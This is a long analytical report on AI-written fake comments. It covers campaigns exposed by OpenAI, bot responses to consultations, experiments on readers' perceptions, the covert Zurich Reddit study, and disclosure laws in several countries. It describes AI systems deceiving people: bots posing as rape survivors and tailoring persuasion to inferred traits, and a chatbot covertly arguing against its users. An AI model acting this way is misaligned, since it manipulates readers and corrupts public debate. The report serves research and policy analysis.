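The votes interested the Cardiff team partly because InoSMI, a Russian website that republishes foreign news, favoured pro-Russian comments with many votes when it turned comments from Western newspapers into articles. Its headlines were along the lines of "Daily Mail readers say…". The articles presented a small minority of comments as the view of the British, German or Italian public.

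Cardiff University linked this method to at least 32 media outlets in 16 countries and to 242 news stories published between February and mid-April 2021, when tension between Russia and Ukraine was rising. The outlets included The Times, the Washington Post, Le Figaro and Der Spiegel. State-owned media and websites belonging to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin spread the material further. Four of Prigozhin's sites once published almost identical accounts of the reaction to a Der Spiegel story within fifty minutes of one another.

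The main audience was Russian speakers in Russia and in Central and Eastern Europe, not British or German readers. They would read that ordinary Westerners admired Putin or disagreed with their own governments, and the name of a respected newspaper made this more believable. InoSMI had 16 million visits in six months and the state news agency Ria Novosti had 127 million, but these figures cover all their content. The researchers did not try to measure whether the recycled comments changed anyone's opinions, and they found only limited signs of the stories getting back to Western readers.

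It is uncertain how many of the original comments were fake. The researchers thought operators had planted some and real readers had written others. Some accounts behaved strangely. In 17 of 20 sampled cases on the Daily Mail site, an account that another user accused of being a Russian troll did not reply and carried on as before, though plenty of sincere people ignore insults too. The researchers admitted they could not confirm Russian state control from public data, and they considered the evidence of coordination stronger among the media that reused the comments.

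A propagandist who wants a comment to quote often doesn't need a text generator, because a popular article about Ukraine will usually have a real comment that makes the desired point. A real comment is also safer to quote, since nobody can expose its author as invented. A generator becomes useful when no real comment fits or when the propagandist needs a large number of comments.

The "Sneer Review" operators used ChatGPT to write dozens of comments in Chinese attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash, and posted the article on an online forum.

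### Campaigns that used language models

Influence operations were using hosted AI models to write comments by 2024 at the latest. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, a Russian group known as Doppelganger used OpenAI's models to write comments in five European languages. Stoic, an Israeli political marketing company, generated comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, but only about 2,000 accounts followed its Instagram profiles.

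OpenAI can study such campaigns unusually closely because it sees what its customers ask for and can search for the same words online. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks from China. One, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers operators who promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute, sometimes by replying to real users' posts on the newsletter platform Substack.

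The company rates impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 means that a campaign stayed on one platform, and Category 4 means that it reached mainstream media. Each rating applies to the whole campaign, including anything it did besides commenting.

| Campaign | Source | Where the comments or posts appeared | Observed reach | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Five (Philippines) | OpenAI, June 2025 | News posts on Facebook; TikTok | Most comments had no reaction, and none had more than nine replies, likes or shares | 2 |
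| Sneer Review (China) | OpenAI, June 2025 | Mainly TikTok and X | Two videos had 25,000 likes between them, possibly many of them fake | Low 3, if the reactions were real |
| Uncle Spam (China) | OpenAI, June 2025 | X and Bluesky | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| Trolling Stone (the Rudnev case, several countries) | OpenAI, February 2026 | Argentine news site Perfil, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Medium | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post | Low 4, because of planted articles |
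| Fish Food (the Rybar network, Russia) | OpenAI, February 2026 | X and Telegram | From 57 to over 150,000 views within one batch | High 3 |
| Data Center Bandwagon, and Tech and Tariffs (China) | OpenAI, June 2026 | Mainly X | Little or none for most posts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | OpenAI, August 2026 | Substack, X, Telegram, Facebook, LinkedIn | Low views for typical posts | Low 3 |

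Only "High Five" and "Trolling Stone" clearly posted machine-written comments under news organisations' posts or articles. "Trolling Stone" received its higher rating because regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles, not because of its comments. Its operators posted most of their comments in reply to articles they had generated themselves.

An Iranian campaign of October 2026 also combined the two methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines" because its operators invented journalists and offered their articles to news sites. They placed almost 100 articles, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026) reports that the campaign's mass-produced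 comments accused the United States of aggression, described Israel as an unreliable ally and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure.

The low numbers of replies and likes in the table are a poor measure of how much machine-written comments matter, because such comments are meant to make an opinion look common. A reader can glance down a column of comments, conclude that most people dislike the vice-president, and leave without replying to or liking any of them. The share of visible comments that the operator wrote is a better measure.

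By that measure, the results vary widely. "High Five" aimed to flood Facebook comment sections. Under one post by ABS-CBN News, a large Philippine news organisation, it generated several hundred comments, but the post received about 23,000. If the true number was 500, that is roughly 2%. "Sneer Review" did much better under its own video, which falsely accused a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments, and the video displayed 199, so most of the apparent audience was probably machine-written. The copied call to violence under the ZDFheute post falls in between, at 37%.

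The difference arises because a quiet comment section is easier to fill than a busy one, and the quality of the writing has little to do with it. This should worry local newspapers more than national broadcasters. An operator who can choose among many articles will also achieve more with the same effort by targeting those with few comments.

OpenAI's record covers only the operators it caught using its models, so it could be missing the more successful campaigns. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. The user's documents described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and open-weight models running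 locally, where OpenAI could not have observed them.

Yet this campaign seems to have failed as well. Most of the posts OpenAI could find had no reactions, and the YouTube videos had single-digit views. The user reported that the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The operators could generate text for free, but they still struggled to keep their accounts from being removed, and the wider effort still employed hundreds of people.

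Operators may continue even though so few people respond partly because somebody is paying them for volume. A firm that can show its client thousands of comments may get paid whether or not they changed anyone's mind. OpenAI connected "High Five" to a commercial marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of its campaign. The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. In "Trolling Stone", a contractor in Pakistan received instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

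### Government consultations

Campaigns can also try to distort the official count of responses when governments invite public comment. The British health department's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses, and the department flagged 90,835, or 76%, as coming from bots. Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who study the influence of business on health policy, obtained some of the data through a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls their study the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation.

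Almost all the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to disagree with restrictions on selling disposable vapes if the flagged responses had been counted, whereas 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported the restrictions. The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead.

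The evidence doesn't show that the senders used AI, although The Guardian called them "AI bots". Nearly all the flagged responses answered just three questions, and every one consisted of multiple-choice answers with no written text, so a simple form-filling program could have produced them. The department said that such responses often arrived in rapid succession from a small number of internet addresses, but it did not disclose its detection methods. Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification or tell who was responsible.

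The 2017 United States consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, drew more than 20 million comments to the Federal Communications Commission. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, attribute most of these to a bot-farm scheme. They counted 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 other proposed rules, which is nearly everything on the government's main comment website since it opened. The consultation took place before language models could write a passable comment on request.

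Such numbers have less legal force than they seem to. As Marcum and Paine point out, US rulemaking law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the distinct arguments matters more under the law. A huge total can still attract press coverage and make a rule look unpopular. But an operator who wants to influence the agency itself would do better to submit a few hundred comments that each make a different, plausible objection, which language models can write well.

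## What fake comments do to readers' views

A fake comment can change what readers believe, what they think other people believe, or whether they trust a discussion enough to join it. Experimenters can quite easily change readers' impressions of what other people believe. Readers' own opinions are harder to change, and the evidence on trust is mostly indirect.

### What readers think other people believe

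The closest tests of political astroturfing come from a small group of communication researchers. In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020) showed 2,353 people comments modelled on Russian propaganda, based partly on material from EU vs Disinfo, an EU project that tracks it. They invented Facebook teasers for news stories from a reliable outlet and put two comments under each. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England, the 2016 US election and the use of toxic gas in Syria. The comments cast doubt on Russia's involvement or, in the story about Syria, on the involvement of the Syrian government, Russia's ally.

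Zerback and Töpfl examined how readers perceive public opinion in a second article on the same three issues, *Forged Examples as Disinformation* (2021). According to the abstract in the University of Passau's *New article published*, just a few forged comments biased readers' estimates of public opinion in the intended direction. But in the set-up that EU vs Disinfo describes, two comments were the entire discussion, so the result doesn't show that two fakes would matter among the 23,000 comments under a popular post.

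*Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In this experiment, 393 Americans read a blog post that either accepted or rejected mainstream climate science, followed by ten comments from ten invented people, all on the same side. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 readers supported the post and answered questions about their own views.

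| Blog post | Comments | Estimated support for the post among 100 readers | Participants' own acceptance of climate science (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the science | Accept it | 64.7 | 3.41 |
| Accepts the science | Reject it | 48.1 | 3.40 |
| Rejects the science | Reject it | 63.5 | 2.99 |
| Rejects the science | Accept it | 47.8 | 3.19 |

Replacing ten friendly comments with ten hostile ones lowered participants' estimate of how many readers agreed with the post by about 16 in 100, whichever side the post took. Participants didn't take the comments at face value, since even when the comments were unanimous, they thought that about a third or half of readers, depending on the post, disagreed with the comments.

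Real threads are rarely unanimous, so an operator usually has to tilt a mixed discussion. Suppose that a share s of the genuine comments favours the operator's side, and that fake comments, all on that side, make up a share f of the whole thread. The share of comments that readers see on that side is then

(1 − f) · s + f

If 30% of the genuine comments favour the operator and 2% of the thread is fake, about 31% of the comments readers see favour the operator. If 37% is fake, as under the ZDFheute post about Iran, that share rises to a 56% majority. In the climate experiment, completely reversing the comments moved readers' estimates by 16 points. At that rate, the 26-point increase from 30% to 56% would move them by about 4 points.

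This is only a rough guide, because the effect may not be proportional. Lewandowsky and colleagues ask whether a single dissenting comment might break the impression of agreement, or whether readers might still see a consensus when only 70% of comments agree. They could not answer this with the threads they used. They also asked about the readers of one blog post, not the general public.

### Early votes

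Readers judge a comment partly by its score. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a site where users share news and rate one another's comments. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 comments a better initial rating and others a worse one. Randomising the ratings let them tell whether a popular comment kept gaining votes because of its score or because it was good.

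The next person to see a comment with a raised score was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of viewers would normally have voted the comment up, 6.6% would do so after its score was raised.

Lowering a comment's score worked much less well. Some readers also voted the comment down, but others voted it up to correct a rating they thought unfair, and the two reactions cancelled out. An operator would therefore do better to vote up friendly comments than to vote down hostile ones. In MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the sociologist Duncan Watts wondered whether this asymmetry came from a generally positive mood on that site.

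The effect also varied by topic. Comments with raised scores attracted more votes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those filed as economics or general news. This makes political comments a promising target for manipulation, though nobody has explained the pattern.

At least part of the effect of a raised score was a change in users' opinion of the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the same groups of users gave a larger share of up-votes, and the researchers found little sign that the score had simply drawn in people who vote generously. But a better opinion of a comment doesn't necessarily change a reader's view of the issue, since someone who votes for a witty attack on a tax may still support the tax.

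### What readers believe themselves

The forged comments in the 2020 experiment changed participants' own opinions and made participants less certain. Uncertainty may be all an operator wants. For example, a government accused of a poisoning gains a good deal if readers conclude that nobody can know who did it.

Zerback and colleagues also tested "inoculation", which prepares people to resist an argument before they meet it. Some participants received only a warning about manipulation. Others also read a rebuttal, either of the exact arguments they were about to see in the comments or of different ones. Only the exact rebuttal worked, and its protection was gone after two weeks. In the second article, the exact rebuttal was also the only method that protected perceptions of public opinion, and again only for a short time.

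This is a problem for publishers because a language model can produce a new argument much faster than an editor can rebut it, and a general notice that some comments may be fake resembles the warning that did little. General warnings have had more success against chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), 3,208 participants across two studies read either a short warning about AI persuasion or a neutral control text before a political conversation. But people talking to a chatbot know to be wary of it, while readers who expect some fake comments still have to guess which ones are fake.

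The climate experiment is more reassuring about readers' own views. Participants who saw the post that accepted climate science held practically the same views whether the comments were friendly or hostile. The difference was larger for the post that rejected the science, but across the whole sample the researchers could not distinguish the effect of the comments from chance. They found a direct effect only among 183 careful readers, who had spent between 100 seconds and half an hour on the comments.

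Lewandowsky and colleagues nevertheless argue that comments change attitudes indirectly, by changing how much agreement readers perceive. Their statistical model predicts that hostile comments under the pro-science post would lower acceptance by 0.13 on the five-point scale, but the actual averages differed by 0.01. The model also assumes that perceived agreement affects personal belief. The influence could run the other way, since people who accept climate science may assume that other readers do too. The indirect effect is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

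### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a trial published in November 2026, tested covert political persuasion over a much longer period. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

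Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, which measure a change against the normal spread of opinions, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference.

This comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion fail. The covert chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and most people probably don't discuss it with a chatbot very often, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that subject. In experiments on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Only removing facts and arguments clearly weakened it.

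Neither condition is much like reading comments. The covert chatbot was a single voice in a private conversation, and gave its user no reason to think the public held a particular view. The open conversation required sustained attention and let the AI answer each person's objections. Someone scrolling through comments sees many short remarks, gets no reply, and believes that different people wrote them. The trial also measured opinions about a policy. A fake-comment campaign might leave those opinions unchanged and still convince readers that most people oppose the policy.

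Comments also lack most of what makes chatbots persuasive. A ten-word jibe about a vice-president, for example, contains almost no information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in 18,978 conversations and found the AI more persuasive, largely because it supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

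Still, a one-way message can persuade people who read it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a British study with more than 42,000 participants in which conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages. The static messages therefore had roughly two-thirds of the conversations' effect. But participants in such studies have agreed to pay attention, while anyone can scroll past a comment. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after people are made to see the message.

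### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paying people for their attention by experimenting on people who didn't know they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, a model chose the best one, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which the researchers had inferred from the user's posting history.

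Some of the bots also posed as rape survivors, people who worked with trauma patients, or Black people opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

The experiment had already ended when the researchers informed the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, though people often describe it as halted. The moderators told users in April, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. In response to the outcry, the university said the results would not be published. It stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports.

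The best-known result is that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, a claim repeated in the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the AI accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. So the bots persuaded some real people, or at least some people said they did. Most influence campaigns have less evidence of persuasion than this.

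The setting was unusually favourable to persuasion, though. Users of r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them and customarily announce when they change their minds. The replies were also long, with a median of 226 words. The "High Five" comments under Philippine news posts were unsolicited and far shorter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 AI comments that the moderators later released. In 43% of them, the bot claimed a personal identity or experience. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience. In 93%, the bot disagreed with or corrected the other person, often while also conceding something. Earlier studies of the forum found that most human replies make no claim to authority.

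These figures describe the comments but don't measure their effect on readers. To find out whether invented experiences persuade people, a researcher would need to compare otherwise similar replies with and without them. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the replies that earned deltas with those that didn't. Even that comparison would have mixed several treatments, because the released data don't show which model or method produced each comment.

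The same problem affects Jaidka and Ahmed's most alarming finding, that many comments contained "triggers" for errors of reasoning. A language model labeled the triggers, and human checkers mostly agreed with its labels. The comments therefore probably did use devices such as vivid anecdotes, but the labels don't show whether any reader reasoned badly as a result. Jaidka and Ahmed also had no human replies from the same threads, so part of the contrast with human writers may come from differences in topic.

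### Simulated readers

Researchers can avoid deceiving real people by simulating them. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a forum with 200 simulated users. Each was a language model instructed to behave like a particular Reddit user, based on that person's past opinions. The researchers added 80 AI agents that always argued against the majority, then ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

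The share of simulated users opposed to capitalism rose from 2% to 35%. On abortion, the minority side grew from 7.5% to 20%, but on feminism it reached only 0.5%. Adding 5 or 20 agents to the abortion discussion had no detectable effect. When the researchers withdrew 80 agents after 10 rounds, opinion soon drifted back, but withdrawing them after 30 rounds left a lasting change of 5.5 percentage points.

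He and colleagues conclude that coordinated agents can steer what a population believes. They explain the differences between topics by arguing that a weak consensus is easier to overturn. But without the agents, 89% of the simulated users favoured capitalism and only 80% favoured feminism, yet it was the consensus on capitalism that collapsed. In another run, a single agent whose posts everybody saw raised opposition among 50 users from 10% to 43%, even though 20 agents among 200 had achieved nothing. An agent's visibility may matter far more than the number of agents, or the simulation may be rather unstable.

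A larger problem is that a simulated user has no beliefs apart from the posts it writes. Language models readily pick up the tone and opinions of the text they read, so a model that reads many anti-capitalist posts may write one too. A person brings years of experience to the thread and can get bored and leave. In their study, He and colleagues checked that their simulated users reproduced the opinion patterns of real Reddit users, but not that real people respond to a coordinated campaign in the same way. Real people in the eight-week chatbot trial barely changed their views. The simulation can help researchers choose what to test, such as visibility, but it is weak evidence of how far real readers' views would shift.

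### Whether influence campaigns work

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of its targets replied. Tadepalli also cites the poor results of the covert operations that OpenAI has exposed.

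The election result is a poor test of the advertisements, because they could have helped the Republicans a little in a year when other things hurt them much more. The low reply rate is better evidence, and it supports Simon's view that the main difficulty is getting people's attention rather than persuading them.

Older campaigns have shown equally little detectable effect. According to the Social Science Research Council, there is still no solid evidence that Russia's social media operations measurably affected the 2016 US election, although researchers continue to argue about it. A shift of one percentage point would be hard to detect among everything else that moves voters, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that such campaigns are harmless, though the difficulty of detecting an effect isn't evidence that they worked.

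Comment sections partly solve the problem of getting attention, because the publisher has already attracted the readers. Sceptics mostly look for changed votes and opinions, but fake comments more easily change how much agreement readers perceive. In the climate experiment, ten comments noticeably changed this perception but hardly changed people's own views, so measuring only their views would have missed the main effect.

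False impressions can still do harm. A politician may drop a policy that most voters support, or a reader who feels outnumbered may keep quiet. Communication researchers call the second effect the spiral of silence, in which each person who stays silent makes the apparent majority look larger and so discourages others from speaking. Fake comments could start such a spiral, and real people would then continue it without any more fake comments. None of these experiments checked whether readers later stopped commenting, so this risk is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

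Fake comments may also damage readers' trust, even if they persuade no one. After the Reddit experiment came to light, some members of the forum asked how the researchers could be sure that the people arguing with their bots were not bots as well. That doubt is damaging on a forum meant for honest disagreement. The political scientist David Karpf has suggested that the secondary effects of people's fears about disinformation may matter more than the direct effects of disinformation itself.

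Those fears also hurt sincere commenters, such as the apparently real Pahlavi supporters whose copied slogans made them look like bots. Readers who have learned to expect fakes will tend to dismiss sincere comments too, perhaps especially when they disagree with them. On the present evidence, the sceptics are probably right that fake comments seldom change many minds about an issue. The stronger case for safeguards is that readers need to know roughly how many real people are commenting.

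## Monitoring by regulators

Wang and colleagues wanted market regulators to monitor anyone who offers comment generators "to a large number of users". They didn't explain what the regulators should look for or how they should respond if they found it. China, the European Union and South Korea have since passed laws that make AI companies disclose machine-written text, and California has had a narrower law on bots since 2019. None of these disclosure laws has led to a well-known penalty for fake comments. The best-known convictions and settlements came under older laws, years after the comments appeared.

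The number of users a service has is a poor guide to the danger it poses. A chatbot with a hundred million customers may produce few fake comments, while a firm with a single political client could produce hundreds of thousands. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't provide a service to anyone. A foreign state can do the same, and would probably ignore another country's regulator anyway. Monitoring comment generators would also miss troll farms whose staff write by hand.

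Still, the proposal would cover many real campaigns. "High Five", "Sneer Review" and the others that OpenAI exposed all used its models, which certainly have many users.

### What a regulator could see

The simplest form of monitoring is a list of providers. China requires companies to pass a security assessment and file their language models with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. By March 2025, 346 services had done so and Shanghai's regulator had penalised three apps that hadn't, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). A regulator can use such a list to find providers to question or shut down, but the list doesn't show what their customers are doing.

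To trace machine-written comments, a regulator would usually need records from both the AI provider and the news publisher. The provider's logs can show, for example, which account asked for forty comments about the vice-president and when, but not where the comments went. The publisher has the records of which accounts posted them.

China's labelling rules create a record that could help investigators trace a comment back to a customer. Under Article 9, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months, which is not very long. One Chinese gang that used AI to rewrite articles had been operating for 21 months before its target went to the police.

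Incident reports would be of limited help. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which it defines as harms such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A few hundred fake comments would be hard to fit into that definition. Much of what the public knows about AI-written comment campaigns comes from reports that OpenAI publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

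### The laws in late 2026

| Law | In force since | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, comment rules | 15 December 2022 | Sites verify commenters and review comments on news before they appear | Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices | Depends on other laws |
| China, labelling rules | 1 September 2025 | AI services label output, platforms check for labels, and users declare AI content | Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities | Depends on other laws |
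| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers disclose bots and mark output; professional users label some published text | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) | The largest platforms assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections | European Commission, for those platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
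| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | AI businesses inform users and label output | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| California, bot disclosure law | 1 July 2019 | People who use bots to influence a sale or a vote disclose them | State attorney general | $2,500 per violation, under a general law on unfair competition |

### China

China's rules go well beyond the 2021 proposal because they also apply to the sites where comments appear. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on Comment Threading Services on the Internet* (2022) require site operators to know each commenter's real identity, although commenters may use an alias in public. Operators must also review comments on news before publishing them, rate users' behaviour and blacklist the worst offenders. The rules cover likes as well as comments.

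Article 12 bans sites and users from misleading public opinion by interfering with comments, whether with software or hired people. It therefore covers hand-written campaigns, which Wang and colleagues' wording does not, and vote-rigging like that in South Korea's Druking affair.

The labelling rules require platforms to look for signs of AI in what their users post. If a file's metadata (descriptive information stored in the file) identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must add a clear notice. If only the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice must warn that it may be. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI output.

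Metadata labels work better for pictures than for comments, because metadata is attached to a file and is lost when someone pastes text into a comment box. Visible labels are also easy to remove. Caixin Global (2025) reported that when the rules took effect, the AI company Zhipu had its chatbot add a disclaimer to copied text. A user can delete the disclaimer before posting, although the rules forbid malicious removal of labels.

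China enforces its rules on a large scale. People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in that year's campaign. Its targets ranged from false information to vulgar content and the impersonation of real people, so the totals don't show how many fake comments were removed, if any. In the 2025 campaign the authorities also prioritised bot networks and mass-produced content. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that the police published ten cases of AI-generated rumours in November 2026, including a fake video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing.

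Two police cases from 2026 come closer to astroturfing. In Shanxi province, three suspects ran a network of more than 7,800 verified real-name accounts, according to the Chinese technology news report *山西晋中网安破获新型网络水军案* (凤凰网科技, 2026). They had bought many of the accounts for 20 to 50 yuan ($3 to $7) each, and they used AI to rewrite articles, including negative ones about the electronics and car maker Xiaomi. The accounts earned more than 1.6 million yuan, and the three suspects kept over 500,000 of it. In Shanghai, the police found that two people were behind all the accounts spreading false sales figures for several carmakers (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

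Both groups wanted to make money from web traffic, and the reports are about articles and rumours, not comments under political news. The authorities also relied on general offences. Prosecutors charged the Shanxi suspects with violating citizens' personal information, and the Shanghai police suspected illegal business operations. These cases show that China can catch commercial networks of fake accounts, but they are weak evidence that its AI rules prevent fake political comments.

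### The European Union

An amendment of July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but the transparency duties in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The only exception was for generative systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to start marking their output. That date has now passed.

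How Article 50 applies to a fake comment depends on how the operator posts it. One method is to use a program that reads a discussion and replies by itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI bots on social networks among the systems whose providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI. An AI agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. A reply bot that complied would have to disclose that it is a machine working for, say, a vape company, so readers would not mistake it for an ordinary citizen.

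If an employee asks a chatbot for fifty comments and pastes them in by hand, the chatbot's provider doesn't have to inform the readers, because they receive the text from a person and are not interacting with the chatbot. As far as is technically feasible, the provider does have to mark the text so that software can identify it as AI-generated, and provide a way to detect the mark. The Commission exempts single words and captions, but most comments are longer than that.

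The firm that employs this person has a separate duty to label text that it generates with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics. The Commission counts conveying opinions, as well as facts, as informing the public. The rule does not cover a short text that conveys neither, so a bare insult might not need a label.

The rule also exempts text that a qualified person has properly reviewed, but only if somebody takes editorial responsibility for it and publishes their contact details. An operator using invented names can hardly do that. Most professional astroturfing with machine-written political comments therefore appears to break EU law, although the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the courts can settle the question.

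The labelling and marking rules have fairly large gaps. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. This exemption is reasonable for someone who wants help with one comment, but an unpaid enthusiast who posts five hundred could also claim it. The marking duty applies to finished AI systems, and the Commission only encourages the makers of underlying models to help. An operator who builds a comment generator from an open-weight model may legally become its provider and therefore have to mark its text, despite having a strong reason not to.

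The EU's AI Act covers foreign operators that direct their output at the EU, but a contractor in Russia would be hard to fine. Article 50 of the Act does not require publishers and platforms to label AI text if they only carry other people's.

Anyone can complain to the authorities about a breach. But a reader who suspects a comment usually doesn't know who wrote it, and the authorities would have to find out before they could fine anyone. The duties have applied for only four months, and no fine for a fake comment is publicly known.

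The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates the sites where comments appear and sets stricter duties for "online platforms" than for other services that store users' content. A newspaper's own comment section can be exempt from these stricter duties if it is clearly a minor addition to the news that readers cannot use separately. The exemption doesn't cover comments on a social network, so the same fake comment can fall under stricter rules below a newspaper's Facebook post than below the article on the newspaper's own website.

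The exemption is not automatic, and a newspaper that uses it still has to deal with reports of illegal content. But a polite fake comment about a new road is rarely illegal. The lawmakers wanted to avoid overly broad obligations, which is sensible, since a local newspaper can't run a compliance department like Meta's. Unfortunately, the quiet comment sections of small newspapers are also the easiest to fill with fake comments.

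The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They must assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of such risks around Romania's presidential election. A year later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who was behind the accounts. Both cases show that the Commission can act against a platform without first identifying the operator of a campaign, although neither case was about comments under news.

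### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to label the output. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties apply to businesses that provide AI, not to people who merely use it, so the Act doesn't require someone running a comment campaign to label the comments.

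One provision resembles Wang and colleagues' idea of watching the biggest providers. Foreign AI companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in South Korea, and having a million daily users there is one way to meet the threshold. This gives the ministry somebody to contact, but a small firm that sells fake comments would be far below the threshold.

Prosecutors have charged comment manipulation itself under a much older offence, obstructing a business by interfering with its computers, which carries up to five years in prison. In the Druking affair, the legal victim was the portal Naver, not the readers who saw the manipulated rankings. This makes the offence easier to prove, since prosecutors don't have to show that any comment was false or changed anybody's vote. The offence applies whether the comments come from people or programs.

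### The United States

US federal law has no general requirement to label machine-written comments. California law prohibits using a bot to deceive people in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or an election vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

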